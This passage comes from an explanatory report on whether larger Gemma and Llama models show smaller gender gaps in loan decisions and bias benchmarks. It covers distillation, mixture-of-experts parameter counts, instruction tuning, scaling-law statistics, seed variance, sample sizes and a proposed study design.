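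| Llama 3.2, text | 1B, 3B | Up to 9T | Both pruned, then distilled | Similar to Llama 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2, images | 11B, 90B | Llama 3.1's text, plus captioned images | No, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with added image layers | Example answers, then preferences |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | About 40T, about 22T | Distilled from a larger model, Behemoth | Example answers, reinforcement learning, then preferences |

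The Gemma figures come from *Gemma 2* and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no token counts and describes the pretraining only as similar to Gemma 3's. NVIDIA republishes Meta's account of the small Llama 3.2 models. The Llama 4 token counts come from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta credits distillation for both Llama 4 models but explains the process only for Maverick.

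The loan study's most favorable result for larger models is that the base 27B Gemma 2 had narrower gaps than the 9B. But the 27B was also trained on 5 trillion more tokens and by a different method, and either difference could have changed the gaps.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B and 70B from scratch on similar amounts of text, though its model card lists a data cutoff of March 2023 for the 8B and December 2023 for the 70B. In this pair, where fewer things besides size differ, the larger model had the narrower gap in only one of six comparisons, though several of the six gave uninformative zeros.

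Training text could also explain the pattern in the photograph tests. Gemma 3's average accuracy gap fell sharply between 4B and 12B, then rose slightly at 27B. Training text tripled between 4B and 12B but grew by only a sixth between 12B and 27B, so the gap fell at the step where text and parameters both grew by the largest factor. The image-reading component can't explain the pattern, because all three sizes share the same one and Google kept it fixed during training.

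### What a small model learns from a larger one

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, called the teacher, gives to the possible next tokens. For each position in the text, the training for the smaller Gemma 2 models minimizes

−[sum over possible next tokens x of P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)]

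Suppose a training text contains "The nurse said that he was tired". Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to "he" after the first four words. If the teacher gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 10%, distillation moves the student toward those probabilities instead, even though this nurse is a man. A small model can therefore learn its teacher's associations as well as those in the text. A small and a large model may then have similar biases because one was trained to match the other, which would hide an effect of size.

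The Gemma Team measured how much distillation improves ability when size stays the same. A 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B teacher. The team also compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| | 200M parameters | 400M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
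| From scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Distilled from a 7B model | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400M model predicted text as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation helped as much in these experiments as multiplying the parameters by 2.5. For comparison, Gemma 2 27B has about three times as many parameters as the 9B. The experiments used much smaller models and did not measure fairness, but they suggest that distillation gave the 9B an advantage the 27B lacked. The 27B had the advantage of training on more text. Comparing the two could therefore overstate or understate the effect of size.

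A network's shape also affects its benchmark scores. The Gemma Team built two 9B models with the same number of parameters, one with more layers and one with wider layers. The deeper model averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks, and the wider one averaged 50.8.

Llama 3.2 1B and 3B depend even more on larger models. Meta made both by pruning a larger model, then trained them to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. A chart that includes these two and an 8B Llama, as *HALF*'s does, therefore compares pruned models with one that Meta trained from scratch.

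### Is Llama 4 Scout a 17B or a 109B model?

Both numbers are correct. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a dense model's layers with sets of smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks which experts process each token. In Maverick, for example, each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token through one shared expert and one of 128 others.

Scout has 16 experts and may route different tokens to different ones, so all 109 billion parameters have to stay in memory, though only about 17 billion are active for any one token. The active count indicates how much computation each token takes, and the total indicates how much the model can store.

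Measuring model size by total or active parameters can lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. In the photograph tests, Scout had the narrowest average accuracy gap of the three Llamas and Llama 3.2 90B had the widest. Scout is the largest of the three by total parameters (109B) but not by active parameters (17B), so the largest Llama has the narrowest gap by the first measure and the widest by the second. The choice also mattered in the tests by Marcuzzi's team, where the strength of gender preferences followed active parameters much more closely than total parameters.

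Maverick is not clearly larger than Scout. It stores almost four times as many parameters, but both models use 17 billion per token. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens, and by that measure Scout is larger because it was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

Gemma 4 adds a third kind of parameter count, "effective" parameters, which the "E" in E2B stands for. According to Google DeepMind, E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total. Most of the difference is in large lookup tables, which take up storage but need little computation. The family also includes a mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B, which stores 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token. It is the second-largest of the five Gemma 4 models by total parameters but the second-smallest by active or effective parameters.

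On many ability tests, this model's total parameter count is the better guide to its performance. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 82.6%, between the 12B's 77.2% and the 31B's 85.2%. The total may not be the better guide to fairness, however.

Mixing the two kinds of parameter count distorts the comparison further. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a paper on another subject, lists 2.3 billion parameters for E2B and 25.2 billion for 26B-A4B in a single column, which makes the second model appear 11 times as large as the first. It is 5 times as large if both figures are totals, and only 1.7 times as large if both exclude parameters that contribute little or no computation per token. A line fitted to fairness scores would have a different slope in each case. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the trend to dense models alone, or by plotting the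 results once for each count and checking whether the conclusion changes.

### Could instruction tuning explain the differences?

Tuning moved the gap more than size did in the loan study, so when two sizes of a model are tuned differently, the tuning may well explain a difference in their gaps. Developers don't always tune every size the same way. For Llama 4, Meta discarded about 50% of its example answers when tuning the smaller models and 95% when tuning Behemoth.

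*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models, including base and tuned versions of Gemma and Llama at several sizes. Comparing a base model with its tuned version holds parameter count and pretraining fixed. The table shows the results on BBQ gender questions whose text doesn't settle the answer. As before, positive bias scores mean that answers follow stereotypes.

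| Model | Bias score, base | Bias score, tuned | Changed to "unknown", share of all questions | Changed to "unknown", share of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −11.5 | −2.3 | 36% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | −3.8 | 0.1 | 9% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | 2.3 | 42% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9 | −0.3 | 15% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.3 | 19.9 | 51% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 | −0.1 | 73% | 99% |
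| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1 | 0.0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 0.0 | 53% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.1 | −0.1 | 42% | 95% |

The last two columns differ because the published rates don't match their definition. Jeong and colleagues define the rate as the share of the base model's biased answers (those that pick either person) that become "unknown" after tuning. But they divide by all 2,836 questions, including those the base model had already answered "unknown". This makes tuning look less effective in larger models, which often had fewer biased answers to change.

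The last column corrects for this by using the share of answers that stayed the same. In Llama 3 70B, for example, tuning changed 171 answers that went against the stereotype and left 34.5% of such answers unchanged, so the base model must have given about 171 ÷ 0.655 = 261 of them. The same calculation gives 317 stereotyped answers, for a total of 578 biased answers. Tuning turned 255 of these into "unknown", which is 44% of the biased answers but only 9% of all questions.

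Jeong and colleagues argue from the published rates that scale alone doesn't determine how well tuning removes bias, noting that Gemma 3 12B improved more consistently than the 27B. With the corrected rates, the effect of tuning in Gemma 3 grows with model size, from 36% to 86% to 95%. In both Llama generations, the effect is still weaker at 70B than at 8B, but the gap is much smaller than in the published rates. Their broader conclusion holds across the two families, though not within Gemma 3.

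The table also supports their main finding, that tuning reduces bias mostly by teaching models to abstain. Tuning changed almost every biased answer to "unknown" in both sizes of Gemma 2. It did much less for the smallest models. Gemma 3 4B became more biased on gender. Llama 3.2 3B improved slightly on gender, but its average score over gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion rose from about 12 to more than 15. Jeong and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from tuning, but didn't test this. Pruning might also explain the result for Llama 3.2 3B.

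The apparent effect of size depends on whether one compares base or tuned models. Among the base models, the larger Llama 3.1 was far less biased than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma 2 was more biased than the smaller one. After tuning, all four scores were close to zero, so a researcher who tested only tuned models could conclude that size hardly matters and miss the differences between the base models.

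Those differences can return when a model has to pick an answer. Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, whose questions offer two people and no "unknown" option. Tuned models that had abstained on BBQ often gave stereotyped answers on UnQover, especially the small ones. The researchers also compared internal activity before and after tuning in five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The similarity was at least 0.94 (1 is a perfect match), which suggests that tuning changed the answers more than the associations behind them. The loan study also allowed only two answers, so a model that had learned to abstain could not do so.

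### When tuning changes and size does not

In *D2.4 Report on Benchmarking and Analysis*, Karanikolopoulos, Papadakos and colleagues tested ten Llama models with Themis, an open platform for measuring bias. Each question offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped option. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and kept only the questions on which the model made the same choice both times. They call the share of questions kept "coverage".

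The table shows how often the tuned models chose the stereotype, with coverage in brackets. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, which group fits a sentence | 82% (51%) | 68% (60%) | 80% (38%) | 83% (51%) |
| StereoSet, missing word | 76% (81%) | 73% (82%) | 73% (78%) | 75% (80%) |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 61% (77%) | 49% (85%) | 56% (77%) | 52% (75%) |
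| WinoBias, pronouns and jobs | 56% (62%) | 73% (55%) | 54% (78%) | 84% (22%) |

The larger model was closer to neutral on three of the four tests in Llama 3, but on only one in Llama 3.1. The sizes are the same in both generations, so something other than size must explain the change.

The 70B models' results on CrowS-Pairs suggest that tuning affects scores. Before tuning, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both chose the stereotype 83% of the time. After tuning, Llama 3 70B chose it 68% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B remained at 83%. This 15-point difference between two models of the same size is as large as the difference between the tuned 8B and 70B models in Llama 3. The models' scores also come from partly different questions because their coverage differed.

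Low coverage makes the smallest models hard to judge. Among base models on CrowS-Pairs, the score rises from 63% in Llama 3.2 1B to 70% in the 3B, 81% in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in the 70B. Coverage also rises over these four models, from 3% to 66%, so the higher scores may not mean that bias grows with size. The tuned 1B's score of 100% is based on only two questions.

### Which comparisons come closest to changing size alone?

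Among the model families in the loan study, the best pair for isolating the effect of size is Llama 3 8B and 70B, compared as base models. Meta trained both from scratch on similar amounts of text, and the larger model is almost nine times the size of the smaller. Gemma 3 12B and 27B are a reasonable second choice because Google distilled both and trained them on 12 and 14 trillion tokens, but the larger model is only just over twice the size of the smaller.

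Researchers have also built sets of models to study size. The best known is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released in 2023. Its eight sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. The team also saved 154 copies of each model during training, so others can see when a bias appears and whether it appears earlier in larger models.

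Pythia also lets researchers change the training text while keeping model size fixed. Biderman's team repeated the last part of training for several models with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, and the models then gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias.

Even this design can't hold everything constant. Every size is trained on the same text, so the 70-million-parameter model gets about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model only 25. Cerebras-GPT, another set from 2023, keeps the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, so its larger models are trained on more text. No set of models can fix both the amount of text and the ratio across sizes, so a fairness trend would be more convincing if it appeared in both sets rather than only one.

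Pythia's main drawback for questions about lending is that its models are weak by current standards. They were trained on about a fiftieth as much text as Llama 3, and the largest is smaller than Gemma 2 27B. On a task as hard as the loan decisions, many would probably give nearly everyone the same answer and show no gap. Pythia's standard models are also base models, while a lender would more likely use a tuned one. To study tuned models, researchers would have to tune every size themselves with the same examples and method.

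## How many sizes and how many people would a scaling claim need?

To show that a gap shrinks as models grow, researchers would need at least five sizes of one family and, on each dataset, roughly a thousand or more qualified people of each sex. They would also have to train each size several times, because two models trained the same way can differ in bias by chance. None of the Gemma and LLaMA studies described so far meets all three conditions.

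### Two sizes always make a trend

If a small and a large model have different gaps, the difference will look like a rising or falling trend with size, even if size has no effect.

The gaps at three model sizes can fall in six possible orders, and two of them are steady (all rising or all falling), so random gaps would look like a steady trend one time in three. The photograph tests by Tan and colleagues included three model families with three sizes each, so chance alone would produce one steady trend on average. The tests showed exactly one, in LLaVA, where the gap widened with each increase in size.

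A straight line has the same problem. Its formula is

gap = a + b × log(parameters)

Two points determine both a and b, so the line passes through them exactly and leaves no scatter for estimating the error. With three points, the correlation must be nearly perfect to be significant at the 5% level.

| Sizes tested | Chance of a steady rise or fall if the order is random | Correlation needed for significance |
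|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certain | No test possible |
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 1 in 60 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 1 in 360 | 0.811 |

These odds apply to one family on one dataset. Someone who tests three sizes on four unrelated datasets has an 80% chance of finding a steady trend on at least one of them.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text it learns from. It usually predicts loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The standard form is

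loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers train a set of cheap models, then choose the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that make the squared differences between predicted and measured loss as small as possible.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered results from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family, they held back the largest size and tried to predict its loss from the smaller ones. They did not fit laws to families with fewer than three models, and they advise that "5 models is a safe bet". The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, close to the 3.5% that loss can vary when a team retrains the same design.

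Five finished models would barely be enough to estimate five constants. The method works because each training run also supplies dozens of partly trained versions, and because the shape of the curve is known in advance. Even so, experts can badly overestimate their precision. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined one of the best-known scaling laws and found that its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, while the original team probably ran fewer than 500.

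Predicting a test score takes another step. For Llama 3, Meta used small training runs to predict loss from computing power, then predicted benchmark scores from loss. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this method only slightly underestimated the largest model's score, even though the small runs used about a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Nobody has published a comparable forecast for an equality-of-opportunity gap in lending.

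### Why a gap is harder to fit than a loss

Loss falls as models grow, but the gap between two groups can change direction, even if both groups improve at a constant rate. In this invented family, each model is four times as large as the one before, and each step cuts the wrongful refusal rate by 50% for men and 30% for women.

| | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men refused | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
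| Qualified women refused | 40.0% | 28.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Gap, in points | 0.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Women's rate ÷ men's rate | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The gap widens with size across the three smallest models and narrows across the three largest. A researcher who tested only one of these groups would describe its trend correctly but miss the opposite trend in the other.

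A gap can also pass through zero as models grow. If it goes from +6 to +2, −2 and −6 points, a line fitted to the signed values falls steadily, while the distance from equality shrinks and then grows again. Fitting absolute gaps instead creates a different error, because chance alone keeps their average above zero, and this effect shrinks as approval rates approach 100%. Suppose a model family treats men and women identically, and its true positive rate rises from 80% to 95% with size. With 100 qualified people per group, the average absolute gap would fall from 4.5 points to 2.5, which looks like growing fairness even though the models were never biased. It is safer to fit the signed gap and then check how far the fitted line is from zero at each size.

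Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fit the ratio of two groups' errors instead of the difference:

ratio = γ × F^Δβ

F is the computing power used in training, γ is the starting disparity, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the two groups improve. A negative Δβ means the disadvantaged group is catching up. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, and interpreted a slope only if its sign was statistically significant at the 5% level.

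Larger models did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Differences between academic subjects shrank as models grew. On one collection, the humanities started 29% behind science and technology, and every subject ended within 5%. Regional varieties of English did not all converge. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the disadvantage relative to US English shrank by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and grew by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria and 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online tended to benefit more from scaling, with a correlation of at least 0.82.

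Held and colleagues also varied the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. Adding parameters changed the disparities between regions, while adding text improved results for all regions and left their relative positions almost unchanged. This is unusually direct evidence that size itself can widen or narrow a group difference. However, the experiment tested how well models predict written text, not how they make decisions about people, and Llama 3 8B took roughly 7,000 times as much computation to train as the largest models tested.

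The slope also depends on who is in the test. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that any scaling law describes one measure applied to one sample of people, and that an improving average can hide groups for whom the model is not improving. They write mainly about larger training datasets, but the argument applies equally to parameters. They also argue that groups may need different measures altogether. In lending, for example, people who fear being turned away would look at wrongful refusals, while people who fear a debt they can't repay would look at wrongful approvals. The paper is conceptual and includes no new scaling experiment. The results for Canada and Nigeria are the kind of divergence it predicts.

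### How often do trends on tasks hold up?

Ordinary test scores often don't improve smoothly with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit a curve to, or showed no trend.

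The trend could also depend on how the experiment is set up. On a set of common-sense questions, one team's results followed a clean scaling law while another's went up and down, partly because the teams offered different numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models were too similar in ability. A comparison of Gemma 2 9B and 27B could show no trend for the same reason, since the larger model is only three times the size of the smaller one.

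Held and colleagues attribute much of this irregularity to prompt formats and scoring. On MMLU, a large exam-style test, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter, and 61% when the researchers scored the letter and the full answer together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as patterns found by observation that may not hold outside the range already observed.

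A loan study should record the probability that a model gives to "approve" as well as its final decision. If the probability for a qualified woman rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the decision doesn't change, but the model is closer to approving her. The decision still has to be the main measure, since it determines who gets the loan.

### The number of people

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose the gap differs by 0.05, or 5 points, between a small and a large model, and that both approve about 80% of qualified people. If each model judges different people, the number of qualified people needed in each group is

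n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × T(1 − T) ÷ change²

= 7.84 × 4 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 2,000

T is the true positive rate, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The factor of 4 appears because the change combines four measured rates (for men and women, in the small model and the large one), each with its own sampling error. The study would need about 8,000 qualified people in all.

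The number rises steeply for smaller changes:

| Change in the gap | Qualified people per group, for each model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 125 |
| 10 points | 500 |
| 5 points | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 12,500 |

The American data in the loan study include about 15 qualified women and 68 qualified men. By the same calculation, if the two models had judged different people, a sample this size could reliably detect only changes of about 45 points or more.

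A wider range of sizes also reduces the number of people needed. If every doubling of parameters narrowed the gap by 1 point, the step from Gemma 2 9B to 27B would narrow it by 1.6 points, and detecting that would take about 20,000 people per group. The step from LLaMA 8B to 70B would narrow it by 3.1 points, and detecting that would take about 5,000 per group.

Researchers can save most of this effort with a paired comparison, in which both models judge the same applications. If the models disagree on a share q of the qualified people, the requirement becomes approximately

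n = 7.84 × 2 × q ÷ change²

| Share of qualified people on whom the models disagree | People per group for a 5-point change |
|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated decisions) | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,250 |
| 10% | 630 |
| 5% | 310 |

Both models now judge the same people, so at 10% disagreement the total falls from 8,000 people to under 1,300. A pilot study would show how much two sizes actually disagree, and evidence from small models suggests it could be a lot. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that when models of the same size were trained on the same text from different random starts, their agreement on multiple-choice questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. For loan decisions with 80% approval, that level of agreement would mean the models disagreed on 16% of people, and the study would need about 1,000 people per group.

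### When pooling families creates a trend

Since few families have five sizes, it is tempting to put many families on one chart. These invented figures show the danger:

| Family | Sizes | Gaps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1B, 2B, 4B | 12, 13, 14 |
| B | 4B, 8B, 16B | 8, 9, 10 |
| C | 16B, 32B, 64B | 4, 5, 6 |

Within every family, the gap widens by 1 point with each doubling of size. But a single line fitted to all nine models shows the gap narrowing by 1.4 points per doubling, with a correlation of −0.76, which passes the usual significance test. That narrowing reflects differences between developers. Perhaps the company that builds the largest models also filters its training text most carefully.

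Pooling model families can also hide a trend. When Marcuzzi and colleagues pooled 12 models from six families, the correlation between size and gender preference was not significant on two of their five tests, although the larger model within a family usually had the stronger preference.

A better model gives each family its own starting level and its own slope:

gap = a(family) + b(family) × log₂(parameters) + error

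Each b is the change in points per doubling, so all three are +1 in the invented data. Fitting a separate b for each family takes more data, as Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sloth*, because every family then needs models of several sizes. Some constants can instead be borrowed from another family, but the accuracy of this method varies widely even for loss. Choshen and colleagues used it to predict the loss of a 7B OLMo model to within 1%, but their predictions for the 175B model in the OPT family were off by 15% to 37%.

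To generalize to other language models, researchers can treat the families' slopes as a sample and estimate their average and spread. The spread matters as much as the average. If the gap narrows by 1 point per doubling on average but the slopes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap would widen in about one new family in four. The number of families limits how precisely researchers can estimate the average. With six families, the 95% margin of error is about equal to the standard deviation of the slopes. With only two, such as Gemma and LLaMA, it is nine times the standard deviation, so researchers could measure both slopes perfectly and still learn almost nothing about a third family.

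### The same size, trained again

Training starts from random weights and processes text in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. If a developer changed only the seed and trained again, they would get a different model with the same size and recipe.

Average accuracy usually differs only modestly between training runs of the same model design. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024) trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B design, changing only the random starting weights. On 1,165 science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.8 points. The sampling error from the choice of questions was larger, about 1.4 points.

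Measures of bias appear to be less stable. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the older language model BERT 25 times. On a test of stereotypes about jobs, where 0 means no bias, the runs averaged 0.45 and typically differed from that average by 0.11. Two runs differed by 0.203, a statistically significant difference between models of identical size. If one had been larger, the difference would have looked like an effect of scale. But 25 runs make 300 possible pairs, and a few would differ that much even if the choice of test sentences were the only source of variation.

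*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports similar instability for individual professions, whose bias scores correlate at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, ten times each. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but the gender-bias scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable, with too few or poorly written questions, and that the models' actual biases differ less. Either way, someone studying scale can't trust a single score per size. Two of the 50 runs also went wrong in training and lost accuracy, both at 410 million parameters, the largest size. A researcher with one run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a faulty model there and might then have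 concluded that scaling had stopped working.

More recent evidence comes from further training of existing models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six versions of a speech model that differ only in random seed. Results for Black speakers, whom the model served worst, varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as a single run's margin of error would suggest. On 23 of 30 measures, changing the seed caused more variation than compression, the design choice under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error.

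Testing more applicants doesn't reduce this variation. Only more runs do. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with unlimited applicants, detecting a 5-point change between two sizes would take

7.84 × 2 × 0.03² ÷ 0.05² = 5.6

or about six runs of each size. With one run of each, the change would have to be about 12 points.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap handles both kinds of error at once by extending the bootstrap to resample training runs as well as test cases. When comparing sizes, researchers can test every model on the same applicants, but they can't match the runs, because a 1B and an 8B model have no starting weights in common.

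A bank choosing between Gemma 2 9B and 27B can ignore training seeds, because it can directly test the particular models it would use. Repeated training runs matter when someone wants to attribute the difference between the two models to size.

### A study design

The main experiment would use models trained for the purpose, since Google and Meta have not released repeated runs of each size.

| Element | Choice |
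|---|---|
| Sizes | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B, all dense and trained from scratch on the same trillion tokens |
| Seeds | Six runs of each size, 30 models in all |
| Versions | Base, and tuned with the same examples and method at every size |
| Datasets | Four, from different countries, with recorded repayment and reliable data on sex |
| People | At least 1,250 qualified women and 1,250 qualified men per dataset, plus unqualified applicants |
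| Formats | JSON, GReaT and LIFT, each with three prompt wordings and the same eight solved examples |
| Main measure | Signed equality-of-opportunity gap, averaged over formats and wordings |
| Reported beside it | Each group's true positive rate, approval rate and abstention rate, weighted F1, and the average probability of approval |

Pretraining all 30 models would take about one and a half times the computation Meta used for Llama 3 8B. That is beyond most universities but small for a leading AI company. The data may be harder to obtain. The linked American mortgage records, with 9,195 borrowers, are about the right size for one of the four datasets, but the German file is far too small and doesn't reliably record sex.

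The researchers should choose datasets on which small models have a gap of at least 10 points, because a gap of 2 points leaves little to narrow. They would have to measure this gap on applicants and training runs separate from those used to compare model sizes. Otherwise they would tend to pick datasets where the small models' gaps were wide by luck, and the gaps would seem to shrink when the larger models were tested.

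A second experiment would run the same tests on released models from at least six families with three or more sizes each, and fit a separate slope for each family. Gemma 3 has five sizes, including a 270M model that Google added later, and Llama 3.1 has three. The experiment would show whether the pattern holds in models that people use, but it couldn't separate the effect of size from that of other differences in how each developer built its models.

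Before seeing any results, the researchers should write down what would count for and against the claim. For example, they could predict that the fitted gap will be at least 5 points closer to zero at 16B than at 1B. If runs vary by about 3 points, the main experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change on any one dataset.

The claim would gain support if the gap narrowed reliably on at least three of the four datasets, in both base and tuned models, and the share of qualified women approved did not fall. It would fail if the 95% margin ruled out a 5-point narrowing on two or more datasets, or if the gap reliably widened on any of them. If size had no effect, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point narrowing on any given dataset.
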